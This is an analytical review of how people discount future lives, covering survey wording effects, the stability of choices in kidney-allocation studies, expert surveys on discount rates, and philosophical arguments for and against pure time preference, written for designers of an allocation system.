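| Lives saved | 1,000 | Shorter | 46.6% | 37.5% |
| Lives saved | 10,000 | Shorter | 35.3% | 22.5% |
| Lives saved | 1,000 | Longer | 26.7% | 28.5% |
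| Lives lost | 10 | Shorter | 18.3% | 12.5% |
| Lives lost | 100 | Shorter | 16.1% | 11.0% |
| Lives lost | 10 | Longer | 10.7% | 9.6% |

The paper lists the delays as 1–4 and 6–9 years in its table of questions, but as 2–5 and 10–13 years in its table of results. The rates fall with the delay either way, but the discrepancy matters a lot when converting them back into lives. At 28.5% a year, one earlier life equals about 7 lives after 7.5 years, the midpoint of 6–9, but about 18 after 11.5 years, the midpoint of 10–13.

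People discounted lives saved far more steeply than lives lost. The questions about saving lives also involved larger numbers of lives, but larger numbers went with lower discount rates, so the difference in numbers can't explain the gap. The plane crash may explain some of it. But rates were also lower for losses in the American rebate study and, for pure time preference, in the environmental study, so the lower rate for losses looks like one of the more consistent effects of wording.

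The wording effect also undermines the survey's headline result, a mean rate of 5.8% for one's own health and 25.6% for other people's. The social figure combines three questions about saving lives, which average 36%, with three about losing them, which average 15%. It therefore depends on how many of each the researchers chose to ask. The private questions were all about losses, so 15% is the fairer figure to compare with 5.8%. Mahboub-Ahari and colleagues also mention a Tanzanian survey in which private and social rates were nearly the same.

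### Choosing for others as the date approaches

A falling discount rate suggests, but doesn't prove, that people will abandon their plans as the date gets close. To find out, a researcher has to ask the same person twice, once in advance and once when the date arrives.

In *Is Generosity Time-Inconsistent?*, Kölle and Wenner (2021) studied 240 people over three weeks. The participants did a dull task, turning eight-letter strings into numbers, which took a little over half a minute per string. In week 1 they divided these tasks between week 2 and week 3, and in week 2 they made the same decisions again. They decided both for themselves and for another participant. A random draw then picked one decision, and people had to do the work it assigned.

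When people planned their own work in advance, they gave 4.9% more tasks to the earlier week than they did once that week had arrived. This corresponds to a β of about 0.91, where β is the one-off discount factor on anything that isn't immediate. When they decided for another person, the difference was 1.2% and β was about 0.97, which was not significantly different from 1.

This is encouraging for people designing an allocation system, because they need judgments about other people. It suggests asking respondents to choose on behalf of patients rather than to imagine being one. But the delay was a week, and the decision only moved one person's work between two dates. When Hagenbach and Saucet's participants had to favour one stranger over another, they leaned towards the one in the present.

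Participants also divided tasks between themselves and someone else. If people are impatient for themselves but not for others, they would be expected to become more selfish when the work is due immediately, but Kölle and Wenner found no such change. A person's β in the decisions without a conflict of interest also did not predict their β in the decisions with one.

Research on delayed giving is less consistent. *Intertemporal Prosocial Choice* (Islam, 2022) combined 11 studies that compared giving now with giving later, where both the giver's cost and the recipient's benefit were delayed. The effect of delay on giving ranged from a decrease of 0.12 standard deviations to an increase of 0.71. Four studies found a significant increase, six found no significant effect, and the largest, with 1,417 participants, found a significant decrease. The average was an increase of 0.22, with a confidence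 interval from 0.03 to 0.41.

The length of the delay, from two days to a year, didn't explain the differences. Studies in which people expected to deal with the experimenter or each other again found larger increases, by 0.4 to 0.65 standard deviations. Islam then tested this idea by telephone with 201 people, who could donate to a charity immediately or a week later. Repeated contact made no clear difference. A pattern across 11 studies can easily be a coincidence, so it was good practice to test it.

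These giving experiments show how willing people are to part with their own money at different dates, so none of them yields a weight on future beneficiaries. Even that willingness seems to depend on details nobody has yet identified.

### A settled weight or one made up on the spot

One explanation is that people already have a weight they give to later lives, and poor questions distort it. If so, better questions should bring the answers closer together. The other explanation is that people have no such weight until asked, and form one from whatever the question brings to mind.

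There is decent evidence that question wording distorts answers, and the clearest case involves uncertainty. In 1995 Keren and Roelofsma offered people 100 florins immediately or 110 in a month, and 82% took the immediate money. When both amounts came with only a 50% chance of payment, 39% did. Immediate money apparently appealed to people partly because it felt certain. In the Maryland survey, leaving out people who expected future lives to be saved anyway also lowered the discount rate. Many of Frederick's question formats agreed in showing no preference for the present, which would be odd if people were making up numbers at random.

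That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because equal treatment is the easiest answer to give. A respondent can repeat the number she is shown or pick equal shares without thinking about time.

The evidence that people construct these weights when asked is harder to explain away. Frederick and Read got weights of 0.01 and 0.5 by changing which blank people filled in. Doubts about the future can't account for that difference, because both questions compared the same two dates. Law and colleagues stated the odds of success in their questions, yet the weight on each later life still changed drastically with the number of lives at stake. Kölle and Wenner used real work and asked the same people in every condition, but a person's present bias in one kind of decision did not predict their present bias in the other.

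People seem to hold some principles quite firmly, such as that lives count equally, that nobody should leave a generation with nothing, and that urgent need comes first. But they probably have no fixed way to weigh these principles against each other, so which one they apply depends on how the question is worded.

### Precautions

A designer who wants a weight for an allocator should therefore use several question formats and give each respondent more than one. At a minimum, the survey should include a choice between two programmes, a matching question in both directions, and a division between dates. Half of the respondents should read about lives saved and half about deaths prevented. The survey should randomise the order of the questions, and every choice should let respondents call the two programmes equally good.

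The question should also say that the later benefit is certain, that it is as large as the earlier one, and that no other treatment will help those people. Saying so isn't enough, because people in the pollution survey predicted cures anyway. The interviewer can ask respondents afterwards how likely they thought each programme was to work, and why they chose as they did. If someone gives the later programme a 60% chance of working, the analyst can account for that doubt separately instead of counting it as indifference to future people.

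It is better to report the result for each question format, and check whether the decision changes within that range, than to average the formats into one number. As the Tehran headline shows, the average depends on which questions are included. For example, the aid fund can save 8 lives today or try to save 12 in thirty years. Even if the later programme is certain to work, waiting is better only if a later life has a weight above 0.67 relative to a life today. The formats that showed no preference for the present gave a weight of 1, so the fund should wait if the programme has more than a 67% chance of success. The pollution question gave a weight of about 0.17 for a delay of 25 years, so the fund should spend the money now. In a case like this, the fund's trustees can't rely on the survey alone and would have to defend their choice on other grounds.

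## How often people change their answer when asked again

Someone may favour one patient on Monday and the other on Wednesday, even when the wording of the question and the facts about both patients stay the same. Cropper and colleagues asked each household about each life-saving choice only once, so nobody knows how much of the wide spread in answers came from real disagreement and how much from people who would have answered differently the next day.

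### The same two patients again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two studies in which participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 of these choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, once each in the first study and twice each in the second. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their details to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. They analysed the answers of 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

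Response instability is the share of times a person's answer to a repeated question differs from their most common answer. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten and patient B twice has an instability of 20%. With two options, the maximum is 50%.

The table shows the second study. The patients also differed in weight, working hours and elderly dependants.

| Repeated pair | Split between people | Answers against the person's own usual choice |
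|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | At least 99 to 1 | 0.4–1.0% |
| 25 years gained after 5 years' wait, or 20 gained after 7 | 63 to 37 | 14.2% |
| 10 years gained after 5 years' wait, or 20 gained after 3 | 53 to 47 | 13.6% |
| 5 years gained after 7 years' wait, or 10 gained after 3 | 72 to 28 | 12.1% |

Boerstler and colleagues report that people went against their usual choice 10–18% of the time on controversial pairs, though the averages in their tables lie between 10% and 14%. Two surveys of the same people would disagree more often than this. If someone goes against their usual choice at random 14% of the time, their answers to the same question asked twice will differ 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 24%, of the time. The figure for the most evenly split pair is about 20% after allowing for the large differences between people. Only five of the 52 people gave consistent answers to every repeated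 pair.

Accidental selections don't explain the changed answers, because people had to confirm each choice in a window and went back in under 2% of trials. Haste doesn't explain them either, since people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds on average for the most evenly split pair, compared with 9.1 for the others). Nor does the number of details to compare, because one of the easy pairs also differed in all five details.

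The best explanation is that some choices are close calls. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail, then added up a score for each patient. People changed their answer more often when the two patients' scores were closer. On the controversial pairs, the correlation between the score gap and the stability of the answers was 0.43.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by much of the same team, supports this. The researchers recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions, about two days apart. The results cover the 404 who passed the attention checks in at least three. Each session again had 60 comparisons, now with eight details per patient, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% depending on the pair, and was lowest when seven details favoured one patient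 and one favoured the other.

The true rates may be somewhat higher, because people who come back for three sessions are probably more careful than those who drop out. The measure also gives rates that are too low when there are few repeats. Over six askings, a person who tossed a coin every time would score about 34% on average, not 50%.

Kidney choices seem no less stable than other moral judgments. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) had 288 people judge six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then judge them again about a week later. 14% of the ratings switched sides, with rates from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma.

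### Fitting a model to each session

Researchers can learn from six repeated pairs whether people change their answers, but little about how. To learn more, they can use all 60 answers in a session to estimate the rule a person seems to be following, then compare the rules from different sessions.

The usual model adds up the differences between the patients:

ln(chance of choosing A / chance of choosing B) = β₁(A₁ − B₁) + β₂(A₂ − B₂) + …

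Here A₁ and B₁ are the two patients' values for the first detail, such as life years gained, and β₁ is the weight the person gives it. A program finds the weights that make the person's actual answers most likely. (An allocator's designers can use such weights to rank patients, which is a separate step.)

Suppose patient A would gain 10 years and has waited 1, while patient B would gain 5 and has waited 7. On Monday, a participant's answers imply a weight of 0.2 per year gained and 0.1 per year waited. A's score minus B's is 0.2 × 5 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.4, so the model predicts a 60% chance that she chooses A. On Wednesday, her answers imply weights of 0.1 per year gained and 0.2 per year waited. The difference is now −0.7, and the chance falls to 33%.

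Model instability is this kind of disagreement between the models fitted to one person's different sessions. Keswani and colleagues had each pair of models predict 10,000 random comparisons, then corrected for agreement by luck:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, the stability is 0.6. Stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12.

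Some of the disagreement comes from the method, because 60 answers are not enough to determine someone's rule precisely. Boerstler and colleagues measured this by creating artificial participants who followed one fixed rule perfectly. Models fitted to each artificial participant's separate sessions agreed only 89% of the time, compared with 80% for real people in the same study. So about 11 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement for real people would have appeared even if everyone had kept to one fixed rule.

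Models of two different people agreed 73% of the time, only slightly less often than two models of the same person. This gap understates how consistent people are, because the same-person models used one session each and were therefore noisier than the models of different people, which used all of each person's sessions.

Instability makes people's answers harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median of each measure, which put 147 in a group that was stable on both and 153 in a group that was unstable on both. When models were trained on each person's own answers, error rates were about 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was 5 points for a language model fine-tuned on everyone's answers together, but that model did worse than the individual models for every group. Part of the gap is unavoidable because no model can reliably predict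 random variation in a person's answers.

### Simplifying a rule and wavering

Keswani and colleagues found signs of two broad kinds of change. People who gave stable answers tended to simplify their rule over the sessions, relying increasingly on the detail they considered most important and less on everything else.

The people who gave unstable answers used many details throughout. In the fitted regression, someone who spreads importance evenly over all eight details would be about 16 percentage points less stable than someone who splits it between two. For some people with unstable answers, the models changed little between sessions even though individual answers varied, but for most, the weights changed too.

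It is hard to know whether those shifting weights reflect changing views, because random answers would also make the fitted weights change. The measure of shift is also cumulative, so it can only go up over time, which explains part of its strong correlation with session number (0.74).

If a participant has a fixed view but her answers vary at random, the designer should ask her several times and take the most common answer. If each answer has a 14% chance of differing from her usual choice, the majority of three will differ from it only about 5% of the time. Repeating the question barely helps when she is close to indifferent. If that chance is 40%, the majority of three still differs from her usual choice 35% of the time.

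If a respondent has changed her mind after thinking it over, averaging her answers is a mistake, because it mixes a view she holds with one she has given up. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong likewise argue that philosophers want people to revise their moral judgments for reasons, and should worry only about changes made without reasons.

Changes that simplify a participant's answers are the hardest to interpret. A participant who ends up looking only at life years gained may have worked out what matters to her, which would make her last session the best guide to her views. But she may simply be tired of answering 60 questions in about 22 minutes, and then her first session would be the best guide. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right. Checking when the answers become simpler could help, because fatigue should build up during a session and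 fade after a rest, while a considered view should persist into the next session.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which ten people judged AI assistants' replies and repeated their judgments after three days. Their "slightly better" judgments were inconsistent, so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. Discarding unstable answers this way is reasonable for judging an assistant, but a survey about present and future patients needs the close calls. They show where someone finds the two options equally good, and that point determines the weight the person gives a later patient.

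Discarding people whose answers change can also bias the result. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied ratings that developers use to train language models. One person had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions, which surely reflects no opinion. But the less consistent raters judged requests to be 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. In the kidney study, the people whose answers changed were those who weighed many details, so removing them would leave an allocator with the views of people who look at one or two.

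### What people say while they decide

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans as they made three choices, each between two kidney patients. Two of the three pairs came from Boerstler and colleagues' study, where people had often changed their answers.

Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot represent. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. The standard model gives every year the same weight, so it treats the difference between one and three years the same as the difference between five and seven. One participant considered whether a patient had any dependants but not how many, because she saw enormous suffering whether one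 child or two lost a parent.

Four of the 20 participants changed their opinion while explaining it. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then began to use it as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some wanted more information before choosing. A survey that forces a choice records such people as having a preference, but their answers may change the next day because they guess differently about the missing information.

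People also had different reasons for favouring patients who had waited longer. Some took a long wait as a sign of urgency, some thought of the years spent suffering on dialysis, and others believed in a fair queue. These reasons lead to the same choice among today's patients but can lead to different choices when a future patient is involved. Someone who will join the list next year has no place in the queue now, but may be in desperate need by then. An allocator that learned only how much weight to give years waited would have no way to determine which reason to apply.

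A short interview is better for interpreting someone's choices than for replacing them. Three choices are too few to test whether someone follows the rule they describe, and people can be wrong about their own reasons. In the larger survey by Keswani and colleagues, the participants with the most stable answers based their choices on few details but rated more details as important.

### Choosing the next question from earlier answers

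Repeating questions takes time, but a program can save some of that time by choosing questions adaptively. It starts with a range of weights the person might have, asks the question that would best narrow the range, updates the range after the answer, and repeats. Hardisty and colleagues tried a simple version called the staircase method.

Repeated measurements of how a person weighs their own money now against money later can agree very closely. *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* (Ahn, Gu and colleagues, 2020) reported a test–retest reliability of at least 0.95, where 1 is perfect, within 10 to 20 questions, which took under two minutes.

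The case against adaptive questions, which are chosen based on earlier answers, comes mostly from simulations. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people with known decision rules and compared adaptive questions with random ones, using up to 50 questions each.

| What the artificial person does | Result of adaptive questions |
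|---|---|
| Follows one steady weighted rule | Better than random |
| Wavers when two patients score about the same | Better, with the best adaptive method |
| Changes rule after 10 questions, 5 details per patient | Better again within about 20 more questions, with the best method |
| Switches to an unrelated rule after 20 or 30 questions, 10 details | Same or worse |
| Uses slightly different weights for every question | Little or no gain |
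| Uses if–then rules with few details, while the program assumes a weighted sum | Same or worse |

Adaptive questions work badly when a person changes their view late, because the program chose the questions to refine the earlier view. A designer who knew that people were still forming their views could improve the results by discarding early answers or giving recent ones more weight, but this would do harm if people were getting tired.

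Estimating a single discount factor for later patients is more like the problem Ahn and colleagues studied than like estimating a rule with ten details, so adaptive questions are worth trying. But some respondents have no finite trade-off ratio, and a program designed to find one will keep searching for it. A sensible compromise is to choose about half of the questions adaptively and the rest at random, then check whether the fitted weight predicts the answers to the random ones.

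### From two present patients to a present and a future one

In these kidney studies, both patients in every pair need the kidney today, so participants never choose between a present patient and a future one. Life years gained measures a benefit that starts now, and years on the waiting list measures time already spent waiting. The weight people give to either is not a discount factor, and nobody can calculate one from these answers.

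The warning about close calls and the methods for measuring instability also apply to questions about future patients, but the figures of 6–20% do not. People may change their answers more often when asked about future patients, because the questions are less familiar, or less often, because they can rely on a principle such as treating everyone equally.

Research on people's own discount rates is only a partial guide. The review *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* reports that discount rates for money are about as stable over a year as personality traits. *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting* reports a phone study of 97 people with weaker correlations between two phases, 0.66 for choices about time and 0.41 for money. A high correlation means that the people who were more impatient the first time were also more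 impatient the second time, but it would be perfect even if everyone's rate had doubled.

A study that questions the same participants more than once could supply the missing data. Participants would choose between a patient who can have a transplant now and one who would have it in six months, two years or ten years. The questions would keep the same wording throughout and specify that both transplants are certain to work. Half of the later patients would already be on the waiting list, and the rest would join it later. The number of life years gained would vary, so that researchers could calculate a discount factor for each delay in each session.

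Some pairs should appear twice within a session, and again after a day, a week and several months. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* explains that the short gap is useful because people's basic values hardly change within minutes, so differences in their answers are mostly measurement noise. If answers change no more over months than within an hour, there is little sign that people have changed their minds. Judging by how many people dropped out of the larger kidney study, the researchers should recruit at least 1,400 to have 400 left after three sessions.

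Every choice should offer "can't decide" as well as "equally good". In the last session, the interviewer would show participants their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by, and why. If a participant says she had forgotten at first that the later patient would be just as ill, that is a reason to use her later answer. If she says she was tired, the answer she gave when rested should count.

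Small changes in the weight could matter to the clinic with the donated kidney, which must choose between eight years of life today and twelve in six months. Suppose a participant's answers give the later patient a weight of 0.80 in one session and 0.67 in the next. Under the first weight, the clinic should wait if the later patient has more than an 83% chance of arriving, but under the second that chance must be above 99%.

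For a public policy, the group's answer matters more than any one person's. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, a plan for a person trade-off study on children's health, argues that decision-makers need to know whether repeating the whole study would give the same overall result. Random changes in people's answers have a limited effect on that result. If 14% of answers flip at random, a true split of 75 to 25 looks like 68 to 32, but an even split stays even, so the median weight hardly moves. A median that drifts from session to session would be a more serious problem, because asking more people would not remove the drift.

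## What economists and philosophers recommend, and their arguments

Members of the public usually answer questions about future lives within minutes, and some would change their answers the next day. Economists and philosophers who publish on discounting have thought about the subject longer, so a designer might reasonably ask them instead. The same four researchers put the same questions to both groups.

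### Two surveys with the same questions

In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed 627 economists whose work on discounting had appeared in 103 leading economics journals between January 2000 and March 2014. Of these, 197 (31%) replied and 185 gave numerical answers. Respondents included 12 of the 13 members of a panel that had advised the US Environmental Protection Agency on discounting.

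Nesje, Drupp and colleagues report the second survey in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*. They searched philosophy databases, asked well-known academics for names, and found only 46 philosophers with relevant publications. Of these, 29 (63%) replied, almost all with comments, but only 15 gave any number and only 11 recommended a discount rate.

Respondents imagined advising an international organisation on public projects that affect later generations. They gave their own values for each part of the Ramsey rule, as global averages over more than 100 years, and separately recommended a social discount rate for "certainty-equivalent cash flows", meaning that the organisation has already replaced each uncertain sum with an equally good guaranteed sum. Respondents also gave the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending, and split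 100% between two grounds for the rate, justice towards future generations and forecasts of financial returns.

| | Economists, mean | Economists, median | Philosophers, mean | Philosophers, median | Philosophers who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended social discount rate | 2.27% | 2.0% | 2.27% | 2.4% | 11 |
| Pure time preference, δ | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0% | 14 |
| η | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 10 |
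| Growth of consumption, g | 1.7% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 10 |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 10 |
| Weight on justice | 62% | 70% | 79% | 80% | 13 |

A rate of 2% was acceptable to 77% of the economists and to all but one of the philosophers who gave a range. The economists' own recommendations ran from 0% to 10%, so their broad acceptance of 2% doesn't mean they agree that it is the best rate.

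The evidence on what economists recommend is fairly good. When Drupp and colleagues followed up with a random sample of people who hadn't replied, the 14 who then gave numbers recommended about the same rate as the original respondents, 2.0% on average. Europeans were more likely to reply and recommended lower rates than everyone else (1.9% against 2.6%), which may have pulled the average down slightly.

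The evidence is much weaker for the philosophers. If their answers vary as much as the economists' do, an average of 11 answers could easily be a percentage point too high or too low. Nesje and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' recommended rates, but a test with so few people could miss a large one. The 14 philosophers who gave no number may also include those most opposed to discounting. Some respondents doubted the whole exercise. One philosopher wanted citizens to settle the rate through politics, and another thought philosophers didn't understand social discounting well enough for the survey to mean much.

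Few economists or philosophers seem to have used the Ramsey rule. Only 36 economists, or 21%, recommended the rate that the rule gives for their own values of δ, η and g. Among philosophers the share was 22%, probably two people out of nine. Economists' values gave an average rate of 3.5%, well above the 2.27% they recommended. Many said they went lower because growth is uncertain or because unspoiled nature will become scarcer. Half of the philosophers recommended exactly the interest rate they had forecast, which is odd because the group wanted justice to count for about 80%.

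### Why 2% is the wrong rate for lives

The economists and philosophers both arrive at a discount rate of about 2%, but from different inputs. The economists' median values give 0.5% + 1.0 × 1.6%, or 2.1%, and the philosophers' give 0% + 1.3 × 1.5%, or just under 2%. Most of each total is an allowance for later people being richer, so an allocator that saves lives should use only the first term, which is 0.5% for the economists and 0% for the philosophers.

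| Yearly rate | Weight on a life in 2 years | Weight on a life in 100 years | Lives in 100 years that equal one now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, philosophers' median δ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5%, economists' median δ | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 2%, recommended for money | 0.96 | 0.14 | 7.2 |

Nesje and colleagues also ran the economists' and philosophers' values of δ and η through a model of climate policy. The effects of the philosophers' lower δ and higher η nearly cancelled out, so warming by 2100 was about 1.4°C with either set of values. These effects don't cancel out when the benefits being compared are lives.

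Even the 0.5% probably overstates how much economists would discount a life purely for its date. One economist explained that δ should reflect a catastrophic risk of about 0.2% a year. Another gave 1% as an "admittedly crude way" of trusting long-run forecasts less. A philosopher gave the rate that people's behaviour implies, which is not a recommendation. A designer who used the median and also simulated catastrophic risks would count some of them twice. Zero was the most common answer in both groups, given by 9 of the 14 philosophers and a quarter of the economists.

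### The case against pure time preference

The argument for a δ of zero has three premises:

1. If two people would gain equally from a good, an allocator needs a morally relevant difference between them to give one less weight.
2. The date of the benefit is not such a difference. It doesn't make anyone less deserving or their need less pressing.
3. Things that tend to go with a later date, such as uncertainty or greater wealth, may be relevant, but the allocator can count them directly.

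It follows that the allocator should not give a benefit less weight just because it comes later. Philosophers who disagree about most other things accept this. Mogensen points out in *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?* that John Rawls, perhaps the best-known modern critic of utilitarianism, rejected such discounting as firmly as the utilitarians did.

The philosopher Derek Parfit answered six defences of discounting in 1984, and he and the economist Tyler Cowen returned to them in 1992. Four of the defences appeal to something that correlates with time, so they challenge the third premise. The defence based on partiality to people close to us challenges the second. The appeal to democracy is about who should decide, and doesn't dispute any of the premises.

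Two cases help to test these arguments. One is a patient whose kidneys are failing slowly and who will need a transplant in two years. The other is a person born a century from now near a store of toxic waste that we could make safer today.

### Risk, investment and wealth

The most common defence of discounting for time is that later benefits are less likely to happen. Cowen and Parfit reply that we should then discount for probability, because probability doesn't always fall with time. If two patients will each need a kidney in two years, and one has a 95% chance of still being fit for surgery while the other has a 60% chance, any rate based on the date gives them the same weight. With the waste store, the risk may even grow with time, since an old tank is more likely to leak than a new one. Discounting for time also misdescribes our belief that a distant harm is less certain, because it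 counts the harm as less bad.

The defence has a decent practical point about risks that are hard to model separately, such as human extinction, which would end nearly every later benefit at once. Nicholas Stern, who led a British government review of the economics of climate change in 2006, allowed 0.1% a year for this risk. That gives the person born in a century a weight of 0.90 and makes no practical difference for the two-year patient. One philosopher in the survey mostly accepted Cowen and Parfit's reply but still thought it reasonable to include extinction risk in the rate, given how complex climate policy is. Designers of an allocator can do the same if they label the figure as a risk and leave that risk out of the simulation.

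The next defence is that resources invested now can earn a return. At 2% above inflation, £1 million grows to about £7.2 million in a century. If treating people harmed by the waste would cost £5 million then, we could invest about £700,000 now to pay for it, instead of spending £1 million on a safer store.

Cowen and Parfit accept that investment returns matter but would include them in the calculation, which shows when they apply. Here they apply only if somebody invests the money, keeps it invested for a hundred years and spends it on the people who were harmed. If a government spends it on roads after a decade, the person born near the store is harmed by the leak and gets no treatment. Money may also be poor compensation for someone the leak would kill. Returns don't apply to the two-year patient, because a kidney can't be invested.

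Defenders of discounting also say that later people will be richer. At 1.5% growth a year, people in a century will be about 4.4 times as rich as we are, so with η = 1 an extra £100 will do them less than a quarter as much good. Cowen and Parfit would discount for greater wealth but not for time itself, since later people may not be richer. One philosopher in the survey put future growth between −2% and 2%. At −1%, people in a century would have about 37% of our income, and the same argument would give their £100 more weight than ours. In either case, the argument doesn't cover how bad it is to die from a leak. At 1.5% growth, the two-year patient will be about 3% richer by the time of the operation but will need the kidney just as much.

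### Excessive sacrifice

Without discounting, a benefit that continues forever can outweigh any finite cost. Suppose a safer store would save one life a year forever. If each life has a weight of 1, the total has no limit, and people alive today would have to give up almost anything to build the store. With a discount rate of δ = 0.5% a year, the total is 1/0.005, or 200 present lives.

Cowen and Parfit reply that people who worry about excessive sacrifice really believe that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount for its successors, not that later lives matter less. They should therefore build that limit into the decision. A discount rate is a bad substitute because it lowers the weight on the person born a century from now by 39% even when protecting them would require almost no sacrifice from us, and it still allows a demand for 200 lives.

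An allocator can apply a limit directly, such as never spending more than a tenth of its budget on people who will need help after 2100. The size of the limit is another moral judgment. The two-year patient raises no such problem, because one operation has a limited benefit. A philosopher in the survey also noted that growing wealth already limits the sacrifice when the benefits are money, so this argument matters mainly if growth nearly stops. Growing wealth doesn't limit the sacrifice when the benefits are lives, because the wealth term drops out.

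### Partiality to nearer generations

Stern called partiality the only ethical argument for discounting that has some traction. Most of us think it is acceptable for parents to care more about their own children than about strangers. Our ties weaken with each generation, from our children, nephews and nieces to our grandchildren and beyond. So perhaps it is also acceptable to care less about each generation than about the one before.

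Mogensen defends a version of this, which he calls discounting for kinship. Kinship here means any family tie that gives people reason to favour one another, whether or not they share genes. He argues that the second premise above overlooks reasons of this kind. A man who cares more about his wife than about a stranger has a reason that comes from his relationship. He doesn't think that the stranger has a lower moral status, or that everyone else should favour his wife too. Similarly, a generation might favour its children without thinking that later people matter less in themselves.

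One of Parfit's two objections was that special ties make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, but the reasons against doing so seem much stronger if the one is your own child. He adds that large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so in a few centuries there may be nobody whom a policy has made worse off.

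Parfit's other objection was that kinship cannot justify a constant discount rate. We owe something even to strangers, and a distant descendant should never count for less than a stranger. Mogensen agrees, and shows that at a rate of 1.5% a year, one of us would count for as much as 1,710 descendants living 500 years from now. That is acceptable only if one of us also counts for as much as 1,710 strangers alive today.

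Kinship therefore works as a bonus on top of the weight that everyone gets. Suppose a stranger has half the weight of one of us, and the other half shrinks by half with each generation of 25 years. The weight on the nth generation is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5ⁿ

which is 0.53 after a century and never falls below 0.5. A constant 2% gives 0.14 after a century and keeps falling.

A discount rate that falls over time can lead a planner to abandon earlier plans. Mogensen accepts this between generations, because later decision-makers are different people with different loyalties and need not agree with us. That argument seems right for plans spanning centuries, but it doesn't justify such reversals in a clinic whose staff replan every month.

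He also acknowledges two limits of the kinship argument. It gives a person in a rich country no reason to prefer a poor stranger today to a poor stranger in a century, since neither is family. It also gives each person a different set of weights, but a public body needs a single set. He responds by asking what everyone now alive should do together. Suppose three people are drowning, including one child of each of two mothers, and the mothers can save two of the three only by working together. They have most reason to save their own two children, though neither has a reason to prefer the other's child to the third person. Similarly, all living people together may have reason to favour the next generation, because it consists of their children.

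This clever argument may suit a global climate treaty, but it is much harder to apply to a hospital or an aid fund, which doesn't act for all of humanity. Even a body that did would struggle to set the floor, because nobody alive would count as a stranger.

Kinship does not justify discounting the two-year patient, who is alive now and belongs to the same generations as everyone else on the list. It justifies at most a reduced weight, with a set minimum, for the person born a century from now. If this partiality is permissible but not required, the designers may also give that person full weight.

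### Younger people alive today

In *"Future generations" are already here*, the economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2012), objects to framing the debate as one between a present generation and future ones. He argues that generations overlap, so discounting later welfare also disadvantages younger people who are already alive.

Quiggin argues that no utilitarian who values living people equally can accept pure time preference, and he considers the argument a knockdown. Suppose a woman, her daughter and her granddaughter are born 25 years apart, and their lives go equally well at every age. At a pure time preference of 3% a year, the mother's lifetime welfare counts about twice as much as the daughter's and more than four times as much as the granddaughter's, even though all three may be alive at the same time. At 0.5%, the ratios are only 1.13 and 1.28, but the mother's welfare still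 counts for more because she was born first.

A reader, James Shearer, replied that policies affect only the years people have left. This is a good objection for an allocator, because it cannot change anyone's past. If everyone lives to 75, a 50-year-old has 25 years left and a 25-year-old has 50. Discounting at 3% reduces the younger person's advantage from 2 times to about 1.5 times, so it doesn't make the allocator save the older person first.

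The problem comes back when two people would receive the same help at the same age. Suppose a programme will give people a treatment at 60 that adds five years of life. At a 3% annual discount rate, someone who is 58 today gets a weight of 0.94, and someone who is 25 gets 0.36. Both are alive now and differ only in when they were born.

The same reasoning extends to a person born a century from now. Some children alive today will still be alive in 2100 and will know people who live well into the 22nd century, so there is no natural point where the present generation ends and discounting could begin. A designer could set one by giving less weight to everyone not yet born, but that would discount people for being unborn rather than discount benefits for their date.

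Kinship doesn't justify the usual formula either. People who favour their family usually value their children's lives at least as much as their own, but a 3% discount rate gives the children half the weight. The overlap matters little for the two-year patient, because nobody's rank changes much over two years.

### Descriptivism and prescriptivism

The last defence is that if most citizens care less about the distant future, perhaps their democratic government should too. Cowen and Parfit distinguish the question of whether a community is right to care less from the question of whether its government may overrule it if it is wrong, and a majority vote is relevant only to the second.

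Economists have long disagreed about how to set the discount rate. Descriptivists base it on people's actual preferences, which they infer from interest rates, saving or survey answers, while prescriptivists base it on moral argument. In the climate debate, the American economist William Nordhaus took the descriptive approach and used 4.5%, while Stern took the prescriptive approach and used 1.4%. In the survey by Drupp and colleagues, 31% of economists found Nordhaus's rate acceptable and 58% found Stern's acceptable.

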